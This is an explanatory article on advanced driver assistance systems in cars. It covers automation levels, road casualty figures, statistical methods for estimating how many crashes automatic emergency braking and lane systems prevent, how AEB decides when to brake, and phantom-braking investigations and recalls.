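# Advanced driver assistance systems: their safety record, public trust and effect on road casualties

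## What driver assistance systems do and do not do

Advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) warn the driver, intervene or share control, while the driver remains responsible for driving. Cameras, radar and other sensors detect lane markings, vehicles and people, and software uses their readings to alert the driver, brake or steer. Most new cars have at least one such system, and many have several.

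Carmakers sell the systems under their own brand names, and a single feature can have a dozen or more names across the market, according to Haghani, Vij and colleagues' *Driver assist technology saves lives* (2025). To reduce the confusion, six US organizations drew up a common vocabulary, last revised in July 2022 and set out in their *Clearing the Confusion* (2024). They are the motoring association AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, the National Safety Council, the automated-vehicle education group PAVE, and SAE, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. The vocabulary sorts the main systems by what they do. Some only warn, some intervene briefly when a crash looks close, and some continuously share the steering or speed control.

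### Systems that warn

Forward collision warning tracks the gap to the vehicle ahead and sounds an alert when it closes too fast, such as when traffic stops suddenly while the driver is looking away. Lane departure warning uses a camera to follow the lane markings and alerts a driver who is leaving the lane. Blind spot warning alerts a driver who is about to pull out to overtake while another car is out of view in the next lane. Rear cross traffic warning alerts a driver who is backing out of a parking space as a car comes along the aisle. None of these systems changes the car's speed or path, so the driver still has to act to avoid a crash.

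### Systems that intervene for a moment

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when it predicts a collision with something ahead. For example, a car closing at 10 meters per second on a van stopped 30 meters away will hit it in three seconds if nothing changes. The system first warns the driver. According to NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide from the US road safety regulator, it then adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently, or applies the brakes itself if the driver does not brake. The car may stop in time, or it may hit the van at a lower speed. Engineers intend both outcomes, since a slower impact injures people less.

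Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes for people on foot, such as a child stepping out between two parked cars, and in many cars it also brakes for cyclists. Reverse AEB brakes for obstacles behind the car, such as a bicycle lying in the driveway.

Other systems in this group act on the steering. Lane keeping assistance briefly steers or brakes to return a drifting car to its lane. Blind spot intervention brakes lightly or steers back if the driver ignores the blind spot warning and starts to change lanes into another car. Automatic emergency steering, which is less common, steers around an obstacle such as a stopped car. Speed-limit assistance is harder to classify because some designs alert a driver who exceeds the posted limit, while others reduce the car's power.

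### Systems that share control

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver chooses and slows down to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In heavy highway traffic, it saves the driver from constantly working the pedals. Only some versions can stop the car completely and set off again. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, including around long highway bends.

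When both work together under the driver's supervision, the car has partial automation. The six organizations prefer the name "active driving assistance", and carmakers use brand names such as Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. On a highway, such a car can follow the lane, slow for a truck and speed up again without input from the driver, who must still watch the road the whole time.

Driver monitoring systems check whether the driver is watching the road. Indirect systems infer attention from steering inputs or from the car's sway within the lane. Direct systems use the position of the eyes or head to estimate where the driver is looking, so a driver who reads a text message for several seconds gets an alert. If the driver does not respond, some cars give stronger warnings and finally stop.

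Lane keeping assistance acts only when the car approaches or crosses a line, whereas lane centering steers all the time. The two are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Haghani and colleagues, transport researchers in Australia, describe lane keeping assistance in one place as a nudge that keeps the car within its markings and in another as steering that keeps it centered. In surveys, a driver who reports switching off "lane assist" may mean either system, and the two have quite different safety records.

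### Why the driver is still driving at Level 2

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the numbered levels used in car advertising and news reports. A feature's level depends on how much of the driving it performs "on a sustained basis" and what remains for the human.

| Level | SAE's name | What the car does continuously | Who is driving |
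|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Nothing; it may warn or intervene for a moment | The person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steering or speed control | The person |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steering and speed control | The person, who supervises constantly |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | All of the driving, under set conditions | The system, until it asks the person to take over |
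| 4 | High Driving Automation | All of the driving, under set conditions, with no need for a person to take over | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | All of the driving, wherever a person could drive | The system |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is at Level 0, the bottom of the SAE scale. SAE does not count AEB or lane keeping assistance as driving automation, because a momentary intervention leaves the driver's role unchanged. NHTSA, however, lists lane keeping assistance as a Level 1 technology, which makes it easier to confuse with lane centering. The scale describes how the driver and the car divide the work of driving and does not rank cars by safety, so buyers should not assume that a Level 2 system is safer than a Level 0 one.

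The levels also apply to features, not whole cars. Someone driving through town with only AEB active is at Level 0. On the highway, the same driver turns on adaptive cruise control and is at Level 1, then adds lane centering and is at Level 2. After switching both off at the exit, the driver is back at Level 0.

At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the human is still the driver. Driving also includes watching for what the system might miss and responding to it, and at Level 2 that is entirely the person's job. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." This is true even of a person who doesn't pay attention. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

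A passenger in a driverless car, such as a robotaxi, may sleep, because the system has to handle whatever comes up or bring the vehicle safely to a halt. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 upward a person is not driving while the feature is engaged, even in the driver's seat. If the lane markings disappear in a construction zone, the only safeguard in a partially automated (Level 2) car may be a human who notices at once and takes the wheel. On an ordinary stretch of highway, though, a Level 2 car and a driverless one can feel much the same from the inside.

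### Background protection and constant supervision

Crash avoidance features and partial automation often come in the same package and use some of the same sensors, but they differ greatly in what the driver has to do. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, crash avoidance features activate only when danger arises, and most drivers who use them leave them on because they are unobtrusive the rest of the time (IIHS, 2024). Partial automation works constantly once it is on, but the driver has to turn it on for each use, and most drivers do so only occasionally.

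Drivers rarely need an emergency system. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts about 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 3,294 billion miles of driving, or one for every 533,000 miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 40 years to cover that distance. The true interval for any one car is shorter, since many crashes involve two or more vehicles and police never hear of some minor ones. Still, an owner may go many years without needing AEB, and in that time may well experience a false activation, meaning a warning, braking or steering action when there is no real danger. Personal experience therefore tends to make these systems look worse than they are.

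Partial automation works well for long stretches, so drivers can come to think they do not need to watch it. They supervise instead of steering, which is duller and makes it easier for their minds to wander. IIHS warns that the technology can create a false sense of security and induce boredom. Partial automation was standard or optional on more than half of the new models on sale in 2023.

The safety evidence is stronger for emergency systems than for partial automation. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) cuts rear-end crashes roughly in half, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (PARTS), a project in which carmakers and the regulator pool their data. IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that the emergency systems in the same cars already prevent.

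### How many people die and suffer injuries on the roads

An estimated 36,640 people died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is 6.7% fewer than the 39,254 deaths in 2024, which were down from 41,025 in 2023. Deaths fell more slowly in the first half of 2026, to 16,750, down 2.5% from a year earlier, according to NHTSA's release of November 10, 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. About 2.42 million people were injured in crashes in 2024, and NHTSA found no statistically significant change from 2023.

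The European Union has more inhabitants than the United States but far fewer road deaths. The European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026) gives a final count of 19,350 for 2025. This is 3% below 2024 and 15% below 2019, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (2026). The Commission also estimates that up to 100,000 people a year suffer life-changing injuries, a much narrower category than the American injury count.

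WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) reports that road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025. The 21% is the fall in the death rate since 2011. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation gives a higher figure of 1.34 million deaths for 2023, along with almost 51 million injuries, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Commits to Cut Traffic Deaths*. The difference between the two death counts is probably due more to method than to two years of progress.

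Many people killed on the roads are not in a car. In the United States, people outside a vehicle, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, made up 38% of deaths in 2024, up from 20% in 1996. In the EU, car occupants make up only 44% of deaths, riders of powered two-wheelers 21%, pedestrians 18% and cyclists 9%, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. A system that recognizes only other cars does little to protect people outside them. New cars with the latest equipment also reach most low- and middle-income countries late. These countries have 92% of the world's road deaths and around 60% of its vehicles, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026).

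The recent decline in the American road death rate coincides with the spread of driver assistance, but that alone does not show that driver assistance caused it. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was standard on only 30.6% of the 2018 models in AAA's *Common Naming for ADAS Technology* (2019), and it has spread widely since. Yet the death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly higher than the 1.08 of 2014, after rising to 1.38 in 2021. Speeding and drink-driving are each involved in about three in ten road deaths, and changes in behavior on that scale can easily hide any effect of AEB.

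### Too little trust and too much

The number of casualties a driver assistance system prevents depends on how well it works, how many cars have it, and how many drivers leave it on. These factors multiply, so even an excellent system loses half of its benefit if half of its owners switch it off.

Drivers can trust these systems too little or too much. Those with too little trust may decline to pay for a useful system, ignore its alerts or turn it off, and so lose its benefit. In Australia, one in five motorists whose cars have these features has switched off at least one. Haghani and colleagues list false alarms, constant beeping and heavy-handed steering among the reasons.

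Overreliance means trusting a system beyond what it can do and so supervising it too little. It can cancel the system's benefit and may also create a danger that the car did not have before. Names may encourage it. In an AAA survey from before 2019, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves. Public understanding may have improved since then, but the concern has lasted. In *Driver Assistance Technologies*, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded that consumers may not fully understand some of these systems. It recommended that NHTSA explain the limits of partial automation on its website, and NHTSA agreed.

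Drivers can distrust any system or rely on it too much. They can assume, for instance, that AEB will stop the car for everything. But distrust does the most harm with emergency systems, because drivers lose a proven benefit, and overreliance does the most harm with partial automation, which depends on a person's attention for long stretches. One driver can easily make both mistakes, switching off lane keeping assistance because it tugs at the wheel and then looking at a phone while lane centering steers. Advice to "trust the technology" would help correct that driver's first mistake but make the second worse.

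## How researchers measure whether a system prevents crashes

Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) can be safer than cars without it even if they have more rear-end crashes in total, because they may have been driven many more miles. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) compared small SUVs and pickups from nine carmakers. Those with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle 6,104 times in 66.8 billion miles, and those without it did so 5,213 times in 23.7 billion miles. Per mile, the vehicles with AEB had 58% fewer of these crashes.

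Even that figure overstates AEB's effect, because equipped vehicles also tend to be newer, and newer vehicles crash less often for other reasons. When PARTS adjusted for model year, calendar year, state and fleet ownership, the reduction fell to 50%.

Crash rates also depend on the driver and the road. Someone who pays extra for a safety package may be a more careful driver to begin with. Interstate highways carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes, according to *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) by Cicchino of IIHS. A highway commuter will therefore have a low crash rate per mile in almost any car.

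To compare groups of cars fairly, researchers need to measure exposure, which is how much each group is driven in conditions where a crash could happen. They seldom have the most obvious measure, mileage, for individual cars, so many use quasi-induced exposure, a method that estimates exposure from crash records.

### Quasi-induced exposure, step by step

As a baseline, the method uses a type of crash that the system cannot affect. For AEB, researchers usually choose crashes in which the car is struck from behind. A car's own AEB does not stop the driver behind from hitting it, and cars that spend more time in traffic are struck more often. Researchers can therefore use the number of cars struck from behind in place of the missing mileage data.

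Researchers first count the target crashes of the equipped cars, which for AEB are those in which the car runs into the back of another vehicle. They divide this by the number of control crashes, in which the equipped cars were themselves struck from behind. They do the same for the unequipped cars and then compare the two ratios:

Effectiveness = 1 − (target crashes ÷ control crashes, equipped) ÷ (target crashes ÷ control crashes, unequipped)

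In an invented example, equipped cars strike another vehicle 100 times and are struck 200 times, while unequipped cars strike 200 times and are struck 200 times. The ratios of striking to being struck are 0.5 and 1, so effectiveness is 1 − (0.5 ÷ 1), or 50%.

If the equipped cars had driven twice as far, they would have struck another vehicle 200 times and been struck 400 times. Both groups would then have 200 striking crashes, so a simple count would show no benefit. But the ratio for the equipped cars would still be 0.5, and effectiveness would still be 50%.

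With only 700 crashes, the 50% in the first example is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, runs from about 32% to 63%. Studies of rarer crashes, such as fatal ones, need very large datasets to produce useful estimates.

The simple formula also ignores differences in driver age, weather and so on. To account for them, researchers use logistic regression, a statistical model that here estimates the odds that a given crash is a target crash and not a control crash:

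log(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × equipped + terms for driver age, weather and other factors

"Equipped" is 1 for a car with the system and 0 for a car without it. Effectiveness is 1 − e^β₁. In the invented example, β₁ is −0.69 and e^−0.69 is 0.5, so effectiveness is again 50%. The regression has the advantage of comparing equipped and unequipped cars with drivers of similar age, in similar weather, on roads with similar speed limits.

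### How PARTS links cars to crashes

PARTS matches carmakers' records of the systems installed in each car with police crash records, using the vehicle identification number, a 17-character code unique to each car. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, holds and analyzes the pooled data, so no carmaker sees a competitor's records. The drawback of this arrangement is that PARTS publishes no results by brand, so buyers cannot learn from it whose AEB works best.

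The first of these studies, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, covered 47 million vehicles and 13 states. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covered 98 million vehicles of 168 models, using build data from nine carmakers that together accounted for more than 80% of US sales in 2023. MITRE compared the build data with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023, and found 7.7 million vehicles that appeared in both. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to study injuries.

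| System | Target crash in the PARTS studies |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | The car runs into the back of another vehicle |
| Pedestrian AEB | The front of the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle, and no second vehicle is involved |
| Lane departure warning, lane keeping assistance and lane centering | The car runs off the road, crosses the center line, hits a fixed object or rolls over, and no second vehicle is involved |
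| Control crash for all of them | Another vehicle runs into the back of the car |

These definitions leave out some crashes that the systems might prevent. PARTS excludes rear-end crashes with three or more vehicles because it is hard to tell which vehicle hit which. It also excludes sideswipes, since the police data do not reliably identify the car that left its lane. For pedestrian AEB, PARTS counts only crashes in which someone was hurt, because minor collisions with pedestrians often go unreported.

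To study injuries, PARTS counts only target crashes with a given level of harm but keeps all the control crashes, including those in which nobody was hurt, because the control crashes are used only to measure exposure. The result combines crashes that AEB prevented with crashes that it made less severe, and PARTS cannot separate the two.

### Insurance claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, compares the number of insurance claims per year of coverage for cars with and without a system. Claims include many parking-lot bumps and other minor crashes that are never reported to the police. Property damage liability claims, which pay for damage the driver does to other people's cars and property, are the most useful for judging AEB, since running into the car ahead usually leads to such a claim.

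Claims data do not let HLDI pick out the crash types or roads that matter for a given system. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of 2015–23 Mazdas that linked AEB alone to a 13% drop in property damage claims. This is consistent with the roughly 50% drop in rear-end crashes that PARTS found, because the 13% covers claims from all types of crash. If rear-end crashes caused a quarter of all claims and AEB prevented half of those crashes, claims would fall by 12.5%.

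The fullest bundle of systems on the Mazdas was associated with a 39% drop. But cars with that bundle were newer and had a better version of automatic emergency braking (AEB), as well as reverse AEB and several other features. The 39% is a reasonable estimate for the whole package, but not for any single system.

Average claim costs can also mislead. Most of the Mazda systems were associated with a higher cost per claim, partly because sensors are expensive to replace and partly because the systems mainly prevent slow, cheap crashes. Suppose an insurer pays ten claims of $1,000 and ten of $5,000. If AEB prevents five of the $1,000 claims, the average rises from $3,000 to about $3,667, even though the insurer's total bill falls from $60,000 to $55,000.

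HLDI has also had difficulty comparing dissimilar cars. Honda's LaneWatch, a blind spot system, appeared to reduce claims, but HLDI's further analysis suggested that other differences between the cars might explain the result.

### Mileage and instrumented cars

Crash rates per mile are easier to understand than quasi-induced exposure, and odometer readings from repair shops, inspections and connected cars have made them more practical. PARTS collected readings for 8.6 million vehicles but had usable mileage for only 44% of the crash-involved vehicles it wanted to study.

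An odometer also doesn't record where the car went or who drove it. This matters most for partial automation, which drivers use mainly on highways, and it is one reason carmakers' statistics on crashes per mile are hard to interpret. Cicchino therefore also looked at roads where the system should make little difference. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had fewer crashes on highways than Rogues with only emergency systems. But they also had fewer on slow local roads, where drivers seldom use partial automation, so the cars or their owners probably differed in some other way.

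Naturalistic driving studies record ordinary trips with cameras and sensors, so researchers can see what the driver was doing before a crash and whether a system was on. But they are expensive and usually too small to provide a useful count of serious crashes. PARTS cites one study of fewer than 1,500 ride-hail cars in San Francisco that found 64.9 crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.5 crashed vehicles per million miles nationally in NHTSA's statistics. The gap is probably due largely to dense city traffic and minor contacts that nobody reports, and the drivers were mostly young men. These studies are better for learning how people use a system than for estimating how many crashes it prevents nationwide.

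### Installed does not mean switched on

PARTS data show which systems a car was built with, but not whether they were on when it crashed. If lane keeping assistance prevented 20% of the crashes it targets when on, and only half of drivers left it on, a study based on installed equipment would estimate its effectiveness at about 10%.

Aukema and colleagues suggest that lane systems may show weak results partly because drivers switch them off, perhaps about half the time. In the Nissan Rogues that Cicchino studied, drivers had to turn lane keeping assistance back on for every trip. The gap between having a system and using it can be even wider for partial automation. Cicchino cites data from General Motors cars equipped with Super Cruise, the company's partial automation system, showing that drivers never used it in 28% of them.

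Most drivers leave automatic emergency braking (AEB) on, so including cars with it switched off lowers its measured effect only slightly. A regulator deciding whether to require a system needs this lower figure, because some drivers will switch the system off. A driver deciding whether to leave it on needs to know its effect when it is in use.

Dividing a system's measured effectiveness by its use rate gives its effectiveness when switched on only if drivers who switch it off have the same crash risk as those who don't, and the two groups may well differ. Connected cars offer a better solution because they can record which systems are on. PARTS has proposed measuring the miles that cars travel with each system active.

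### Careful buyers and incomplete police reports

How often drivers are struck from behind depends much more on how much they drive than on how well. Someone who often texts at the wheel will run into other cars more often than most drivers do, but won't be struck from behind much more often. If attentive drivers are more likely to buy cars with AEB, quasi-induced exposure will overstate AEB's effect, because some of the difference in crashes will be due to their driving.

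Adjusting for distraction would help, but police often cannot know that a driver was looking at a phone, and states record distraction differently. Aukema and colleagues counted distraction, alcohol and drugs as present only when the police report recorded them. Police reports usually give the posted speed limit, not the car's actual speed. The regression adjusts for age, sex and vehicle type, which removes some of the difference between buyers, but probably not all of it.

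In *AI at the Wheel*, the economists Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) tried to get around the problem by using records of every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including those that never crashed. They compared trim levels, which are versions of the same model sold with different equipment. The most expensive version of the Acura MDX, for example, got driver assistance in 2015, the middle version in 2018 and the basic version not at all during the study. If the systems prevent crashes, each version should have fewer crashes after it gets them, relative to the versions still without them.

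The economists found 11% to 14% fewer accidents of any type. They assumed that people did not buy a more expensive version of a car just to get driver assistance, which is plausible because these versions also have nicer seats and stronger engines. Household data from Texas gave this assumption some support, since the kind of people who bought the more expensive versions did not change systematically when the systems were introduced. Careful buyers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit, but the economists could not determine which system produced it.

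Maheshri and colleagues also object that earlier estimates do not account for drivers becoming more aggressive because they feel protected. This objection is less convincing against PARTS, which uses real crashes. If AEB led people to follow too closely and hit more cars, the PARTS data would already include those crashes. However, PARTS would miss any increase in other types of crash, which the Texas study would detect.

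### When almost every car has the system

As a system becomes more common, researchers have fewer cars without it to use for comparison. About half of the model year 2019 vehicles involved in crashes had no automatic emergency braking (AEB), but few vehicles from later model years lack it. Researchers therefore have to compare an equipped 2022 car with an older one, and some of the difference in their crash rates will have causes other than AEB.

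PARTS corrects for other improvements in newer cars by looking at unequipped cars from model years 2015 to 2019. Because these cars lack the system, any improvement from one model year to the next must have another cause. PARTS assumes that the same yearly improvement continued after 2019 and subtracts it from the apparent benefit of the newer equipped cars.

Suppose the log odds of a target crash fell by 0.02 with each model year among unequipped cars, and were 0.75 lower for an equipped 2022 car than for an unequipped 2019 car. Without correcting for model year, the estimated effectiveness would be 53%. Three years of general improvement account for 0.06 of the difference, and the remaining 0.69 corresponds to an effectiveness of 50%.

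The correction is sensible, but it depends on a trend that PARTS can hardly check, since so few recent cars lack the system. If cars improved faster after 2019 for other reasons, PARTS overestimates the effect of driver assistance even with the correction.

Researchers can also compare a model that has the system as standard with similar models from other brands. Cicchino (2017) did this in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* for two Volvo models with low-speed AEB. This avoids comparing buyers who chose the system as an option with buyers who didn't, but Volvo drivers may still differ from drivers of other brands.

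### Whether the control crash is a fair yardstick

Quasi-induced exposure fails if the system changes the number of control crashes. A car that brakes hard by itself might surprise the driver behind and be struck more often. In Cicchino's 2017 study, cars with both forward collision warning and AEB were struck from behind 20% more often per insured year than cars without them. In the first invented example, a 20% increase would raise the equipped cars' control crashes from 200 to 240 and make the system look 58% effective instead of 50%.

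When PARTS used mileage, it found the opposite, with AEB-equipped vehicles struck from behind 6% less often, though a second version of the analysis could not rule out a difference of zero. A 6% drop would make a system that is 50% effective look about 47% effective. The PARTS result probably deserves more weight for today's cars because it uses actual mileage and newer models, while the crashes Cicchino studied date from 2010 to 2014.

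The two methods also give similar estimates of AEB's overall effect. Using the same vehicles and adjustments, PARTS got 50% from mileage and 48% from quasi-induced exposure. Cicchino (2023), in *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes*, found a similar benefit for AEB on pickups whether she used control crashes or years of registration for comparison.

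As more cars have AEB, all cars become less likely to be struck from behind, including those without it. This makes control crashes rarer, which further complicates the measurement. Aukema and colleagues saw signs of this and adjusted for the year of the crash.

The evidence that quasi-induced exposure works is much weaker for lane systems. PARTS estimated a 13% reduction in road departures using mileage and a 15% reduction using quasi-induced exposure. The similarity of these estimates is weak evidence for the method because the confidence interval for the mileage estimate runs from a 25% increase in crashes to a 40% reduction, so almost any result would have been consistent with it.

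Crashes in which a car is struck from behind may be a poor control for judging lane keeping assistance, because they happen mostly in traffic, while cars more often run off the road in rural areas with high speed limits. If people with lane keeping assistance do more of their driving in cities, they will have many control crashes and few road departures even if the system does nothing. Adjusting for the speed limit removes only part of this bias.

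There were too few fatal crashes for PARTS to produce a reliable estimate for deaths alone. It plans to study them using a national database of fatal crashes and a different measure of exposure.

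## Automatic emergency braking for vehicles ahead

Carmakers introduced automatic emergency braking (AEB) to keep drivers from running into the vehicle ahead, and it still does this best. To avoid a crash, the system has to brake while there is still room to stop. But the earlier it brakes, the more likely it is to brake when no crash was coming. This trade-off helps explain why AEB sometimes brakes on an empty road and why it prevents fewer of the worst crashes.

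### From sensor to brake

AEB uses a forward-facing camera, radar or both, as Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* Radar measures distance by timing the echo of its radio waves, and closing speed by the change in the echo's frequency. A camera is better than radar at telling a car from a road sign and at showing which lane the car is in.

Radar and cameras have different weaknesses. A stopped car and a metal sign above the road can produce similar radar echoes, because both approach a moving car at the car's own speed. Cameras lose detail in darkness, glare and heavy rain. If a car has both sensors, the software can check one against the other, but engineers have to decide what it should do when the readings conflict.

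A camera can also estimate the time to a collision without measuring distance. When a car approaches an object at a steady speed, the time left equals the width of the object's image divided by the rate at which that width is growing. If the width grows by 5% in a tenth of a second, about two seconds are left.

The sensors take new measurements many times a second, and the software links them into tracks, each following one object. It predicts where the object should appear next and compares this with the new measurement. A real car keeps matching the prediction, while a stray reflection usually disappears. But if the software waits for five matching measurements at 20 per second, the check takes a quarter of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 7 meters.

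The software must also predict the car's own path from its speed, its rate of turn and the lane markings, since a parked car at the roadside is only a danger if the car is heading for it. For an object in the path, the basic measure of danger is the time to collision:

Time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car traveling at 100 km/h (27.8 meters per second) reaches stationary traffic 83 meters ahead in three seconds. It takes 15 seconds to reach a truck 83 meters ahead that is moving at 80 km/h, because the closing speed is only 20 km/h.

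This formula assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, so it underestimates the danger when the car ahead is braking. Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 meters per second, 30 meters apart, and the front car starts braking at 6 m/s². After one second the gap is 27 meters and the closing speed is 6 meters per second, so the formula gives 4.5 seconds. But if the front car keeps braking and the driver behind does nothing, they will collide in about 2.2 seconds. The software therefore also has to estimate how hard the vehicle ahead is braking.

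Most systems respond in stages, starting with a warning. A driver may need 1.5 seconds to react and may then brake less hard than the car could. At 100 km/h, a driver who reacts in that time and brakes at 7 m/s² needs a warning about 3.5 seconds before the collision. Automatic braking at 9 m/s² can start as late as 1.5 seconds before it. Because warnings must come earlier, false warnings are likely to be more common than false braking.

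Some systems brake partially before they brake fully. The jolt alerts the driver, and partial braking by mistake does less harm than a mistaken emergency stop. Partial braking also shortens a full stop that follows. A car travelling at 100 km/h that first brakes at 4 m/s² for 0.4 seconds then needs 38 meters to stop instead of 43.

If the driver still does not respond, the system brakes as hard as it can. In many cars the driver can cancel this by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator, which the software treats as a sign that the driver is in control.

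### The last moment to brake

A car traveling at speed v that brakes with a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). If it starts braking exactly that far from a stationary car, it stops just short of it. Dividing this distance by the speed gives the time to collision at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash:

Latest time to collision = (v² ÷ 2a) ÷ v = v ÷ 2a

A deceleration of 9 m/s² is hard braking on a dry road, and 5 m/s² is a plausible figure for a wet one.

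| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Latest moment to brake, dry | Latest moment to brake, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 11 m | 0.8 s | 1.4 s |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 43 m | 1.5 s | 2.8 s |
| 145 km/h (90 mph) | 90 m | 2.2 s | 4.0 s |

If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, v is the closing speed, so the system can wait longer before braking. Real systems need slightly more time than the table gives, because brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force.

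At higher speeds, AEB has to brake earlier, when the vehicle ahead may still move out of the way. Suppose a car has almost stopped to turn into a driveway and will leave the lane one second before the car behind would hit it. At 50 km/h, AEB can wait until 0.8 seconds before the predicted collision, by which time the lane is clear. At 100 km/h, it has to brake 1.5 seconds before, while the turning car is still in the lane. To the driver behind, who can see the turn signal, this seems like a false activation.

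The driver might also be about to steer around the obstacle. A car accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² takes √(2 × 1.8/5) ≈ 0.85 seconds to move 1.8 meters, roughly the width of a car, whatever its forward speed. At 50 km/h, a driver who has not started to swerve when AEB has to brake is too late to avoid the obstacle by steering, but at 100 km/h the driver still has about 0.7 seconds to start. The software cannot distinguish a distracted driver closing fast on a slow car from one who is about to overtake it.

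Distant vehicles are also harder for sensors to detect and place in the correct lane. A car 1.8 meters wide takes up nearly 10 degrees of a camera's view at 11 meters but only about 1 degree at 90 meters. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 meters, the lane shifts sideways by 6 centimeters over the first 11 meters and by 4 meters over 90 meters, more than the width of a lane. A small error in the predicted path can then lead the system to treat a car in the next lane as directly ahead.

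A new US standard requires automatic emergency braking to activate at up to 90 mph, but preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In November 2026 the agency proposed giving carmakers more time and asked for data on false braking.

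### Why an accurate system still brakes by mistake

Real emergencies are so rare that even a very accurate system can produce more false activations than correct ones. In a hypothetical example, a million cars each have one real emergency every 20 years and meet 1,000 harmless situations a year that look a little like one, such as a car ahead turning off the road. If AEB brakes in 99% of the real emergencies and one in 10,000 of the harmless situations, it will brake correctly 49,500 times a year and falsely 100,000 times.

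In one year, these cars have 50,000 real emergencies, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates in 49,500 of them. They also encounter a billion harmless situations, and AEB activates in 100,000 of those. Two out of three activations are therefore false, although the system handles 99.99% of harmless situations correctly. The average owner experiences a false activation once every 10 years and a real one about once every 20.

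Engineers can reduce false activations by making the software wait for stronger evidence. Suppose this cuts them from 100,000 to 10,000, but AEB then brakes in only 80% of real emergencies. Only one activation in five would be false, but AEB would fail to brake in 9,500 more emergencies each year.

Whether a stricter or more sensitive setting is better for automatic emergency braking (AEB) depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Most false activations frighten the driver but do no damage, while failing to brake in an emergency often ends in a crash. That favors the more sensitive setting, unless false braking leads many drivers to switch AEB off. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas better sensors and software can reduce both.

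### Phantom braking complaints and recalls

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes suddenly for no apparent reason. The main danger is that the driver behind runs into the car.

NHTSA has investigated several such cases. In 2019 it began investigating the Nissan Rogue after more than 840 drivers complained to the agency or to Nissan, according to Claims Journal (2019). There were reports of 14 crashes and five injuries. Nissan had already offered owners a free software update, and NHTSA planned to examine whether the company's response was suitable.

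In March 2024, NHTSA began a preliminary investigation of 250,712 Honda Insights and Passports after 46 complaints (Claims Journal, 2024). The agency later expanded the investigation to more than 290,000 vehicles and moved it to an engineering analysis, the last step before a possible recall. By then Honda had acknowledged 412 reports, according to Accardi's *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes*. Regulators may therefore receive only a small share of drivers' complaints.

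In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles from the 2025 and 2026 model years because a fault in the front camera's software could make them brake too early and too suddenly. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 376 reports, including four crashes in which a vehicle following closely hit a Hyundai from behind, and four alleged injuries. Hyundai decided on the recall about 16 months after it began investigating in January 2025. Because the fault was in the software, Hyundai could offer an update without replacing the camera. General Motors had earlier recalled nearly 56,000 midsize trucks over miscalibrated camera software, after 234 complaints and reports of four crashes.

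False braking by a heavy truck can be more dangerous for other drivers than false braking by a car. NHTSA has upgraded its investigation of AEB on Daimler trucks from the 2017 to 2022 model years. The agency has 347 reports, 24 of which involve a crash or fire. One of the manufacturer's reports is classed as a fatal incident, although NHTSA counts no deaths.

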